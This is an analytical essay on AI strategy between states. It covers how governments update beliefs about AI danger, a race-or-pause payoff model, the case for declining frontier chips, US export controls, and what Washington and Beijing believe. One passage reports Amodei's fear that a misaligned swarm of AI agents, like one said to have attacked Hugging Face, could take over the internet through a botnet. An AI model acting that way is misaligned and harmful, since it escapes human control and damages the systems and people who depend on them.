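It is reasonable, up to a point, for governments to interpret evidence in light of what they already believe, because ambiguous evidence means little without some theory. Suppose one government thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, and another thinks there is a 2% chance. Both learn of an accident that is four times as likely if the pessimistic view is true. The first should now put the chance at 80% and the second at about 7.5%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree. A government would be misperceiving the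 evidence if it counted only what suited it, for example by treating a quiet year as proof that AI is safe and an accident as proof that its rival is careless.

Jervis (1988) warned that leaders could believe very dangerous policies were safe or, late in a conflict, that war was inevitable and striking first was the only way to limit destruction. A state racing to scale AI might wrongly believe its own systems are safe, and its rival might wrongly conclude that the race will inevitably lead to war and that it must strike first to limit the damage.

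John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato are more optimistic about governments, arguing in *How States Think* (2023) that most states are rational most of the time. Gluck (2023) explains in *What Makes a State Rational?* that they divide rationality into two parts. A state is rational about its goals if it puts its own survival first. It is rational about its strategy if its policy rests on a credible theory and results from real deliberation. A theory is credible if it has realistic assumptions, a consistent account of what causes what, and support from the historical record. Deliberation is real if officials can argue freely, without silencing, coercing or lying to one another, even if one leader makes the final decision.

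Mearsheimer and Rosato judge whether a state is rational by how it made its decision, so a rational state can still fail. They count Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as rational and the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as irrational. In *Thinking Like a State* (Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo, 2023), an exchange in *Foreign Affairs*, they explain that the Iraq decision relied on discredited theories, including the idea that the United States could impose democracy by force. They add that senior officials shut down debate about what would follow the fall of Baghdad.

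This test is close to the evidence-relative standard but more lenient, because conflicting theories can all be credible. The theories that Mearsheimer and Rosato approve concern international politics, not AI. If their test were applied to AI, the theory that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world and the theory that power comes mainly from diffusion might both pass, because each has a causal story and some support. Two states could then be equally rational even if one raced and the other held back. Putting survival first would not decide between the theories, since advocates of both racing and restraint say that survival is at stake.

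The critics' main objection is that nobody could prove the theory wrong. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders form beliefs, argues in the exchange that the definition can't separate real deliberation from a "performative ritual". Mearsheimer and Rosato regard Russia's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022 as rational. Days before the invasion, Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council at which every member agreed with him. Yarhi-Milo says that if this was vigorous and uninhibited debate, it is unclear what constrained debate would look like. Debate also doesn't reliably remove bias. In experiments she cites, groups making foreign policy decisions were no less biased than individuals.

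Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that people answering survey questions for a small reward behave differently from leaders making life-and-death choices. They add that Yarhi-Milo found no evidence of irrationality in the ten supposedly irrational decisions they defend. But as Gluck observes, their case studies are too brief to rule out irrationality. For instance, they report that President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers before escalating the war in Vietnam, but give almost no detail about what was said.

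The objection weakens the claim that most states are rational more than it weakens the test itself. Where good records exist, historians can find out whether officials heard opposing arguments and whether anyone punished the people who made them. Outsiders rarely have such records for a recent decision about AI, least of all from a secretive government. Without them, their verdict on whether the decision was rational should be tentative.

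### Correcting one error and not the other

A government that corrects only one of two mistaken beliefs can end up with a worse policy than before. A variant of the model by Roussel and colleagues shows how. The original ties the speed gained by racing to the 15% risk of catastrophe, while the variant separates the two and changes only q, the risk of catastrophe that the state believes in. The speed gain, B, stays at 1.5 because skipping a safety test saves the same number of weeks whether or not the test would have found a fault.

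As before, W is the winner's advantage, C is the cost of losing control, and L is the state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. The state pauses if its rival pauses when:

C ≥ W × L × (1 − e^(−B)) ÷ q − 1

It pauses even if its rival races when:

C ≥ (1 − q) × W × L × (e^B − 1) ÷ q − 1

The table applies these formulas to two evenly matched states, so L is 0.5. We calculated its figures ourselves, and Roussel and colleagues did not publish them.

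| Believed W | Believed q | Pauses if the rival pauses: C at least | Pauses even if the rival races: C at least | Choice when C is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.9 | 7.5 | Pause |
| 1 | 2% | 18.4 | 84.3 | Race |
| 1 | 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | Pause |
| 0.1 | 15% | Below 0 | Below 0 | Pause |

Suppose the evidence supports a W of 1 and a q of 15%, so AI is both decisive and dangerous. A sceptical government thinks it is neither, and puts W at 0.1 and q at 2%. It pauses, which is the right choice despite its mistaken beliefs. Then it sees what the newest systems can do and raises W to 1, but keeps q at 2%. It now races, whatever its rival does. It pauses again only when it also corrects its belief about the danger.

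With a W of 1, a q of 15% and a C of 10, a rival with accurate beliefs will pause whatever the state does. The state's payoff is then 0.50 if it pauses too and −0.53 if it races. The half-corrected belief leads it to race, so learning something true about AI's power has lowered its payoff. If the rival had been racing anyway, the mistake would have made very little difference to the state's payoff, because pausing alone gains a state almost nothing.

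The order in which a government learns about AI's power and its danger matters. If the government had learned about the danger first, it would have moved to the bottom row of the table and then to the row above, and it would have paused throughout. Someone advising a sceptical government should therefore explain the danger before the power, or both together. Advisers who talk only about what superintelligence could do for its owner may start the race they fear. Concealing AI's power would be a bad way to prevent this, because the government will probably find out from the companies that sell AI.

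The government does not need a perfect estimate of the danger. With W at 1 and C at 10, it races if it puts q below about 3.5%, does what it expects its rival to do if it puts q between 3.5% and 13.7%, and pauses whatever the rival does if it puts q higher. If the rival is holding back, raising the government's estimate of q from 2% to 5% is enough to restore the pause.

This result depends on keeping B at 1.5. In the original model, with σ at 0.1, lowering the risk to 2% also cuts B to 0.2. Racing would then gain the half-corrected government so little speed that it would pause. The result also depends on what the evidence supports. If superintelligence is decisive and the true risk is 2%, racing is the right policy, and the sceptical government was wrong to pause.

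The example also treats the beliefs as separate, but they should influence each other. As Katzke and Futerman point out, a system that can defeat foreign armies can also defeat the army of the state that built it. A government that learns how powerful AI is therefore has reason to raise its estimate of C. If that estimate rose from 10 to 20, the government would pause as long as its rival did, even with q still at 2%. So a half-corrected belief is often a failure to think through what one has just accepted, though not always, because power alone does not make a system disobedient and so does not determine q.

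### When experts disagree

The evidence-relative standard is easy to apply when the evidence supports one conclusion. On the danger of AI, published expert estimates range from below 1% to above 50%, though for different outcomes and periods. Parfit's definition refers to what the evidence gives "decisive reasons" to believe, and here that may be very little. A critic can't fairly call a government irrational just for siding with one group of serious experts against another.

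Someone still has to decide who counts as a serious expert. Mearsheimer and Rosato have a similar problem in deciding which theories count as credible. *Realism meets reality* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023), a review of their book, notes that their approved list consists of theories from the major schools of their own field, and suggests that this is a bit circular. If AI companies decided which beliefs about AI are credible, they would be judging claims their revenue depends on. Academics who have built careers on predicting either disaster or disappointment have a stake too. A government does better to hear people with opposing interests and to ask each of them in advance what evidence would change their mind.

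A government could also give each view some weight. Suppose it trusts two groups of experts equally, and they put q at 2% and 15%. Because the payoffs in the variant change linearly with q, the government can use the average, 8.5%. With W at 1 and C at 10, it should then pause if its rival does and race otherwise, which neither group would have advised. The average is no more reliable than the estimates behind it, but using it keeps the government from ignoring either group.

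Even when experts disagree about the risk, critics can find fault with how a government reached its view. The government may have chosen experts for their conclusions, or never asked about the danger. It may hold beliefs that don't fit together, such as that AI will soon outthink every general and that a few engineers can easily supervise it. A critic can make any of these charges without knowing the true value of q. The demand for a credible theory and real debate is more useful here than its opponents admit, because it directs attention to faults a government could correct.

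### Acting without probabilities

Some uncertainty, perhaps including that about superintelligence, may be too deep for any percentage to mean much. Gluck says that Mearsheimer and Rosato think leaders can't work out the probabilities of events in world politics, and so can't choose by comparing expected values. He replies that some events are plainly more likely than others, so the United States is right to spend more on preventing terrorist attacks than on preparing for a British landing in Massachusetts.

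Gluck suspects that their realism explains their position, since realists often advise a state to prepare for conflict because it is possible, even if unlikely. This rule doesn't work well for AI because a state faces at least two possible disasters, domination by a rival and loss of control, and racing to prevent the first can bring about the second. The state therefore can't tell how to prepare for the worst until it has decided which disaster is worse and how much each policy would change the likelihood of each.

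One way to choose without probabilities is to minimise maximum regret, which means picking the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. In the miners case, blocking a shaft could lead to ten more deaths than the best choice, while leaving both open could lead to only one more. In the invented AI example, the largest possible regret is 100 for racing, 40 for stopping and 10 for building slowly. But the answer depends heavily on which possibilities one includes. If a slow builder might fall permanently under its rival's control, a loss of 100, building slowly looks no better than racing.

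A government can also calculate how high the risk would have to be to change its best policy, then ask whether the true risk is likely to be above or below that level. With W at 1 and C at 10, it should match a rival's pause whether q is 5% or 12%, so it doesn't need to know which is right. If q could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 20%, better evidence could change the decision, and the government should be willing to pay a lot for it.

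When a state can't get that evidence in time, it should somewhat favor policies it can reverse, as Sullivan and Feldman advise. Racing is hard to reverse if it provokes a rival or ends in loss of control. Restraint is usually easier to reverse, but not if it lets a rival gain a permanent lead. How long a state can safely wait therefore depends on how quickly it could catch up.

### The right policy for the wrong reason

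Suppose a mayor evacuates her town because she dreamed of a flood, and the next day the river bursts its banks. Judged by the facts, she chose well. If forecasters had predicted the flood and she had ignored them, evacuating was still right on the evidence, because the evidence-relative standard assesses what she did, not why she did it. If no forecast pointed to a flood, evacuating was a mistake on the evidence, though it saved lives. In both cases, her dreams are not a reliable basis for the town's future decisions.

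A government can likewise deserve credit for a policy but not for the judgement behind it. The sceptical government in the example was right to pause, on the evidence, though it misjudged both AI's power and its danger. How much credit its reasoning deserves depends on whether its scepticism was reasonable at the time. It might have studied how slowly earlier technologies spread and concluded, after a real debate, that AI would do the same. Mearsheimer and Rosato could call that conclusion rational even if it proved false. If the leader disliked computers and nobody dared to argue, the government would have reached the same policy by accident. A reasonable doubt can become unreasonable if a government doesn't revise it as evidence accumulates.

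A state that holds back from acquiring chips often has several reasons. The finance ministry may want to save money, the security services may distrust foreign suppliers, and a few scientists may worry about losing control. *Flawed Strategy*, a review of a book by the historian Beatrice Heuser, describes how she challenges the habit of treating states as unified players. To explain a state's restraint, an analyst has to ask which of these reasons were strong enough to change the decision. If any of them would have been enough alone, the policy can survive the loss of one, but if only the cost mattered, a fall in prices could end it.

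A right policy adopted for a wrong reason may not last. In the example, a government that puts q at 2% and C at 10 pauses regardless of its rival only while it thinks W is below about 0.13. Between about 0.13 and 0.57 it pauses only if its rival does, and above 0.57 it races. A government that puts q at 15% pauses at every value of W. So restraint that comes from doubting AI's power, unlike restraint that comes from fear of losing control, gives way as AI becomes visibly powerful, which is when mistakes would do the most harm.

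Governments are also likely to notice AI's power before its dangers. A company has good reason to publicise a model that proves a theorem or wins a military contract, while a system with hidden faults may pass its safety tests. There are exceptions, such as the break-ins of 2026, from which the public learned more about the danger than it had from many tests. But a government that waits for accidents to correct its view is taking a considerable risk.

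This fragility also affects a rival that is deciding whether to trust the state. Suppose the rival is 90% sure that the state is pausing now, but sees a 50% chance that the state will change its mind about AI's power and start racing before either side has built a superintelligence. The rival's confidence that the pause will last is then 45%. In the trust dilemma between evenly matched states, where both believe that the winner takes everything and that racing carries a 15% risk, that would be enough for the rival to pause too if C were 5, but slightly too little if C were 3. Roussel and colleagues expect differences in belief, and what each side knows about the other's beliefs, to affect whether a moratorium is rational, but they leave the question to future work.

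A government that holds back because it doubts AI's power can make its restraint more durable by studying the danger now, while it has little desire to race. If the danger proves serious, the government will have another reason to hold back even if it later decides that AI is powerful. It could also join an agreement with inspections, which would slow a change of policy and give its rival some warning. But a government convinced that the winner takes everything and that the danger is slight would have a strong reason to leave the agreement.

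## The case for and against declining frontier chips

A government offered frontier chips from abroad must choose between racing and restraint when it decides whether to buy them. It might decline because extra compute raises the risk of catastrophe, because it would come to depend on a rival supplier, or because the chips won't earn back their cost. Only the first reason makes the refusal restraint about AI itself. A government that refuses foreign chips so that its own chipmakers can grow is still scaling, by a slower route that it hopes will be more secure.

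These refusals look alike from outside, but they would end under different conditions:

| Ground for declining | Would the state take equally good chips made at home? | What would end the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | No | Reliable ways to control advanced AI |
| Dependence on a rival | Yes | A secure supply |
| Poor return | Not at the same price | Lower prices or better results from scaling |

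### Dependence on a rival supplier

Chinese developers saw in late 2026 how much dependence on foreign computing power can hurt them. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. Moonshot, a Beijing developer that rents much of its compute abroad, usually releases a major model every six months. According to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, it expects to need a year or more if it loses that access entirely. A complete cut-off is not certain, because American officials will consider requests from existing providers case by case, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) explains.

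Moonshot was renting chips, but a state that owns its chips can keep using them after the seller stops selling. The fear of a cut-off is therefore a better argument against renting than against buying. A cut-off would only stop an owner from replacing its chips or adding more, which could even be a reason to buy as many as possible while sales last.

The better argument against buying foreign chips is that it slows the domestic industry. Anton Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, argues that Chinese companies choose Nvidia chips over Huawei's because Nvidia's currently work better, and that this delays the development of Chinese chips and software that work well together. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* doubts that imports hold China back, since its government can pay for domestic chips while using foreign ones. Both can be partly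 right, because a government can fund chip factories whatever its companies buy, but engineers learn to get good results from a chip mainly by using it. The government could therefore require companies to do part of their work on domestic chips and let them use imported chips for the rest.

### Marcus's argument that more chips won't pay off

Soon after President Trump allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025, reports suggested that China might not want the chips. In *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Beijing may have realised that buying more GPUs will not lead to AGI, and that it is too early to stockpile hardware that loses value quickly. He thought the first country to understand this could gain a big advantage in whatever comes after large language models. He also listed other possible reasons for China's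 reported reluctance: protection for domestic chipmakers, supplies from the black and grey markets, Chinese copies of the H200, and fear of backdoors, which Nvidia denies exist.

Whether Marcus's reasoning is good advice for chip buyers doesn't depend on China's motives. Even if language models never lead to AGI, a chip can pay for itself by helping to write software or answer customers' questions. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His company sells such models, but Moonshot's expected delays also suggest that developers can't easily do without compute. Whatever replaces language models may also need a lot of compute.

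Depreciation is a sound but limited reason to delay buying chips. If a chip costs $30,000 today and an equally good one will cost $18,000 next year, a buyer who waits saves $12,000 but loses a year's use. Waiting is better only if that year's use, minus the cost of electricity, is worth less than $12,000. This may be true for a country that lacks the engineers or data centres to use the chips soon, but probably not for one whose developers are already short of compute.

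### The risk-based case

The argument for declining chips because AI is dangerous has four premises and a conclusion:

1. With more chips, the state will have more capable frontier AI.
2. More frontier capability in this state makes a catastrophe more likely, through its own systems or by making a rival hurry.
3. The catastrophe would harm this state too.
4. The benefits it would give up are worth less than the harm it would avoid.
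5. Therefore it should decline the chips.

Compute helps those who train frontier models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, or roughly four to seven months per doubling. A state that doubled its frontier compute with one large purchase might therefore gain three to seven months.

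However, many imported chips will never train a frontier model. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, says in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that the H200's main strength is inference for large language models. A country with no frontier developer that buys 10,000 chips for its hospitals and banks adds almost nothing to frontier capability, so the first premise is false for that country.

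The premise is more plausible for a country that has frontier developers, because they can move chips between jobs. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, of which 70,000 serve customers and 30,000 train models. If it buys 50,000 more and uses them only to serve customers, it can move 50,000 of its old chips to training. Its training capacity then rises from 30,000 chips to 80,000, even though none of the new chips train models. This is the extreme case, because unmet customer demand would probably take up much of the new capacity.

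The second premise depends on what the state does with its new capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A country behind the leader would reach that level later, perhaps with weaker safeguards, but it would still add another place where control could fail. However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, rather than being fixed, and that well-made AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. A state that used most of its new compute for safety tests and defence might reduce the danger.

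The third premise is easy to accept for loss of control, since an AI system that could take over the internet would not be confined to one country. It is weaker for misuse, because a government that wants to attack its neighbours with AI may expect the harm to fall mostly on them.

The fourth premise requires weighing the benefits of chips against the added risk of catastrophe, which few governments have tried to do. Suppose a country with an income of $2 trillion a year regards its own destruction as a loss of 50 years' income, or $100 trillion. If chips would bring it net benefits of $20 billion, it should decline them if they add more than 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000, to the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose also that the overall risk from AI is 5% and rises in proportion to the world's frontier compute. If all the new chips went to frontier work and increased that compute by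 1%, they would add 0.05 points to the risk, and the country should decline them. If only a tenth went to frontier work, they would add 0.005 points, and the country should buy them. The break-even share is 40%.

Nobody knows whether risk rises in proportion to compute, and all the other figures here are invented. They still show why a government could have a selfish reason to decline even a purchase that adds very little risk, and why its intended use of the chips matters so much. The case for declining chips meant for frontier training is much stronger than the case for declining chips in general.

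### Objections to declining

Declining chips may not reduce the world's compute, because Nvidia has had more customers than chips and a chip that one country declines will probably go to another. Mowshowitz (2026), who says he owns Nvidia shares, makes a related argument against American sales to China in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, where he says that every chip made for China is one that America doesn't get. The chips that a country declines may end up with the leader, whose systems are the most advanced and possibly the most dangerous. This makes the problem with pausing unilaterally worse, since the rival keeps racing and has extra chips. The risk-based case for declining then depends on there being fewer countries at the frontier, or on the leader using a longer lead to slow down.

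Another objection is that the rival will pull ahead. ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not "draft" off, or benefit from, American progress. Drafting includes distillation, cheap second-hand training data, published research and theft. It keeps a country that declines chips from falling ever further behind, because a wider gap leaves more to copy. A Reuters review of more than 300 documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation in China had spread from research into industry.

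That protection is getting weaker. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data distillers can harvest by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Distillation also can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing distillation mainly affects post-training for intermediate releases, while limits on rented compute affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. A country that declines chips should therefore expect to fall further behind than it would have a year ago. Whether it can accept this depends on whether a rival's lead would be decisive, and a secure nuclear force makes that less likely.

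Rivals may also misread the refusal, since several of the possible motives Marcus lists are compatible with racing. Suppose a rival thinks a state is 20% likely to be holding back out of caution, and expects a cautious state to refuse chips 90% of the time and a racing state to refuse them 60% of the time to help its own chipmakers. After a refusal, the rival should raise its estimate only to about 27%. If the state also opened its largest data centres to inspectors, which a racing state might do only 5% of the time, the same calculation would give 82%. To reassure a rival, a government has to do something a racing government would be reluctant to do, so refusing foreign chips while subsidising domestic ones isn't enough.

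The rival may also worry about a later sprint. A state could store chips, or wait until better algorithms let it do more with the chips it already has. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI (Zhipu) released a model with 750 billion parameters, or weights. The company says a new design makes the model as good as others with two to three trillion. If better algorithms each year halved the compute needed for a given result, a state with a quarter of the leader's chips could match the leader's present model in two years.

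A state that never bought the chips would find it harder to sprint than one that bought them and left them idle, because it would first have to order the hardware, build data centres and get them working. Its rivals would probably notice. Better algorithms don't remove the need for compute. ChinaTalk argues that the side with more chips can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect the side with fewer to find better algorithms first. Most discoveries also spread to both sides. For a few years, declining chips constrains what a state can build, but this effect fades unless the state tightens its limits.

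Compute also gives a state bargaining power. A leader has little reason to make concessions to a state that has already given up the means to compete. And if a later agreement aims at equal capabilities, every month the state falls behind adds a month to the lead that the leader must give up. But the state has some leverage even without owning chips, as long as it has the right to buy them and its rival believes it might. A government inclined to decline chips should therefore first ask what it could get in return, and decline without conditions only if it thinks the danger is too urgent to wait.

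### Whether the leader would slow down

A trailing state can also affect the risk by changing what the leader does. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that American companies can't slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" are building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he said more precisely that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If he is right, a country that declines chips gives the leader more time for safety work, and everyone benefits if the leader uses it.

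Suppose, again using invented figures, that declining the chips lowers a laggard's chance of coming first by 10 percentage points, but creates an even chance that the leader slows down. If a slower leader would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, the expected reduction is five points. Declining is then worthwhile if the laggard considers the difference between second place and catastrophe more than twice as large as the difference between first and second place. That is not a high threshold for a government that takes extinction seriously.

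The calculation fails if the leader won't slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. She argues that American fear of losing to China has become partly detached from measured capabilities. Tests consistently put Chinese models months behind, but Americans point instead to China's electricity, its engineers or its many AI users. If she is right, a laggard could decline every frontier chip and leave the leader just as worried.

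ChinaTalk is more hopeful, concluding that the United States could restrict its own compute or delay new releases without losing its lead, partly because Chinese developers would then have fewer new models to copy. But if this is right, the laggard's restraint is less valuable, because the leader can already slow down without help. Declining chips matters most when the leader would slow down if its lead were somewhat longer, and there is little evidence that this is true of the United States. A laggard would do better to ask the leader to commit to slowing down than to hope it does so out of gratitude.

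### The same dispute among sellers

American arguments about export controls address the same purchase from the seller's side. Amodei supports both a slowdown and tight controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his September essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres outside China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted to prevent unauthorised distillation. These measures support his three-step plan, in which AI companies admit independent evaluators, democracies coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce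 the risk.

When ChinaTalk asked him earlier how he could support export controls after warning about races, he replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed" and that he worried about a United States and China that were equally matched. A close race between informed rivals is also the most dangerous kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. His company has a commercial interest too, because it competes with Chinese open models, as a researcher at Tsinghua University pointed out in response to the essay.

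Export controls affect the lead far more than most safety rules would. Astral Codex Ten cites an IFP projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Proposed sales of an advanced Nvidia chip to China would have cut the ratio to about two. The safety laws that American states were considering might add 1 to 2% to the cost of training, which would reduce the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. An American who opposes safety rules because they help China therefore has much more reason to worry about chip sales.

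In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, Smith (2026) separates controls on chips from controls on the equipment for making them. Hardly anyone in the American debate wants to sell China the equipment, and he thinks there is a debate about chips only because that ban has worked. If China could make plenty of good chips, it would matter much less whether Nvidia sold it any.

Critics reply that controls provoke the race they are meant to win. Chinese officials and state media called Amodei's essay a bid for technological hegemony and a plan for containment. In KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks how cooperation on safety would look to Beijing while the United States withholds frontier compute. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) sees a contradiction in seeking an overwhelming lead in a technology that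 one thinks might escape control.

Leicht makes a narrower version of this criticism. The 2022 controls were meant to keep China from building frontier AI, not to hold back its economy. A ban on chips designed mainly for inference, such as Nvidia's H20, would look like an attack on China's plan to use AI in every business. Beijing might respond with sabotage, a state-run AI project, new limits on rare materials or earlier action against Taiwan. Leicht does not say the United States should sell the H20, and one of his own objections is that imported chips would let China export more of its own.

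The evidence that export controls provoked China to race comes mostly from Chinese officials, who would have reason to complain about effective controls whether or not they had that effect. China also wanted its own chip industry before 2022. But a country that has lost access to chips has more reason to distrust the seller than one that declined them, even if both end up with the same number. A seller that wants its rival to have fewer chips should therefore prefer a voluntary limit, as long as it can verify that the rival is complying.

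A third group thinks strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is near. In February 2026 Brookings cited Zhipu's GLM-5 as a sign that controls were not working, because it relied entirely on domestic chips and had coding abilities similar to those of American models. By November Zhipu's next flagship model was late, and the new limits on overseas compute threatened to delay it further. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to sell chips to China so that its developers keep using Nvidia's software. Mowshowitz thinks Huang would be wrong even if AI were an ordinary technology, because American customers want more chips than Nvidia can make. That reply would lose its force if the shortage ended, but the argument about buying time for safety would not, because it depends more on how near dangerous AI is.

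### Policies between buying and refusing

A state could buy only some of the chips on offer, giving up part of its frontier capability while keeping much of the ordinary benefit of AI.

| Policy | What the state keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buy for inference only | Most ordinary uses | Frees older chips for training |
| Cap training sites | Ordinary uses and smaller research projects | Loosens as algorithms improve |
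| Declare a limit | Freedom to change course | Easy to break unnoticed |
| Reciprocal limits with inspection | Ordinary uses, and restraint by the rival | Needs a willing rival |

Buying chips only for inference would suit a country without a large stock of training chips. Leicht argues that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model, although it could use them to improve existing ones. The distinction between training and inference chips is becoming less useful, because developers now put much of their effort into post-training, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the best. SemiAnalysis, quoted by Qian, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 5% of their compute for post-training in early 2024, and projects 55% for late 2026. Producing those answers is inference, so chips that are good at inference can also help build better models.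 Renting inference abroad partly avoids this problem, because the chips' owner can see more of what the customer is doing, but the owner can also cut off access.

Moving chips between jobs doesn't get around a cap that covers every chip, whether imported, domestic or rented. But a cap can be loose, like the American one on H200 sales, which allows exports to China of up to half the number sold to American customers. At that limit, the United States would add only two H200s for each one China added, compared with its present tenfold lead in total compute.

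A buyer that cared about risk could instead cap the number of chips at each training site. A training run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take five years on 5,000, so a country could own many chips in small sites and still be unable to train a frontier model quickly. It would have to stop developers from linking the sites together. It would also have to lower the cap over time, because if algorithms became twice as efficient every year, 5,000 chips would do the work of 20,000 after two years.

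A state can easily declare a limit it doesn't intend to keep, so a rival should not give the declaration much weight at first. The state could make it more believable by letting independent evaluators work inside its AI companies, as Amodei proposes for companies in democracies. In some countries, government supervisors already work alongside bank staff. Evaluators could report a secret training run, but a government determined to cheat could move the work to a laboratory the evaluators don't know about.

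Reciprocal limits with inspection are the most valuable of these policies in a trust dilemma, because they reduce the danger from the rival as well as from the state itself. They are also the hardest to agree on, because the leader wants to keep its lead and the laggard doesn't want its inferiority made permanent. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while seeking coordination with China, so under his plan China would accept limits and get no chips in return.

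A trade might suit both sides better. The leader could sell chips for ordinary use and slow its own frontier training, and the laggard could accept inspections and a cap on its training sites. The laggard would get the compute it needs to spread AI through its economy, and the leader would get time to work on safety without relying on an unverified promise. The leader would still risk freeing the laggard's other chips for secret training, so it should sell chips in small batches and stop if the laggard refuses entry to inspectors. A cautious laggard can offer this trade before it declines any chips. If the leader rejects it, the laggard can still limit its own training sites and buy chips for everything else.

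## What Washington and Beijing believe about advanced AI

A government would trade chips for inspections only if it saw some danger in frontier AI, and what it asked for in return would depend on how powerful it expected AI to become. The belief that superintelligence will bring decisive power is separate from the belief that it could escape control. Almost every government accepts a weaker version of both beliefs, namely that AI matters a great deal to the economy and the armed forces, and that careless or malicious people can do harm with it. Observers often mistake evidence that Beijing or Washington holds the weaker beliefs for evidence that it holds the stronger ones.

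### Plans, speeches, budgets and conduct

Outsiders have to infer what leaders believe from what governments publish, say, pay for and do. National plans are fairly careful evidence, because officials have argued over the wording. But the wording has to suit many ministries, so it is often vague, and others can interpret it broadly. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes state-backed Chinese laboratories that justify their AGI research with a creative reading of "AI+", the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. Such research shows what the laboratories' scientists want, but it may reveal little about what the cabinet intended.

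Speeches commit a government to less than plans do, and leaders tailor them to the audience. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a government seriously fears losing control of AI, and its leader then says that AI must always stay under human control. If 95% of governments with that fear would say so, and 80% of those without it, the observer should raise the estimate only to about 34%.

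The terms American and Chinese officials use for advanced AI can also be misleading. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the whole technology "super intelligence", or SI. When his officials mention superintelligence, they may just mean a chatbot. In Chinese, the usual term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a language model that does many jobs. Qian thinks readers could safely assume Beijing meant general-purpose AI when it used the term in 2017, but can no longer assume this.

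Budgets are harder to fake than public statements, but they can be ambiguous, because a data centre that can train a frontier model can also serve hospitals and factories. In the United States most of the money comes from private companies, so it shows what their managers and investors believe rather than what Washington believes. A government's conduct is often the best evidence of its beliefs, but it usually has several possible motives, as when a government refuses chips.

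Companies and factions make it harder to say what either country believes. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, explained his path to AGI in an interview shortly before his company's stock market listing, when he had shares to sell. In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has had to play down differences with the Commerce Secretary over chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). National strategy depends most on the beliefs of the few people who can settle such disputes, above all Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

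### Is Beijing trying to reach AGI first?

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a September 2025 essay in The Wire China, argues that China's strategy serves long-term development and that the companies racing to AGI are American. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, finds little evidence that China has been racing for dominance through superintelligence, and warns that Americans who insist there is such a race could bring it about. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said in December 2025 that China did not strike him as "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is near and will change everything.

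Influential people in China also talk this way. Qian cites Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy and thinks delivering AI to everyone matters more to China than chasing AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China wants AI for practical problems of development. Both men may believe this, but China has fewer chips than the United States, which also gives them a reason to say the contest is about something other than AGI.

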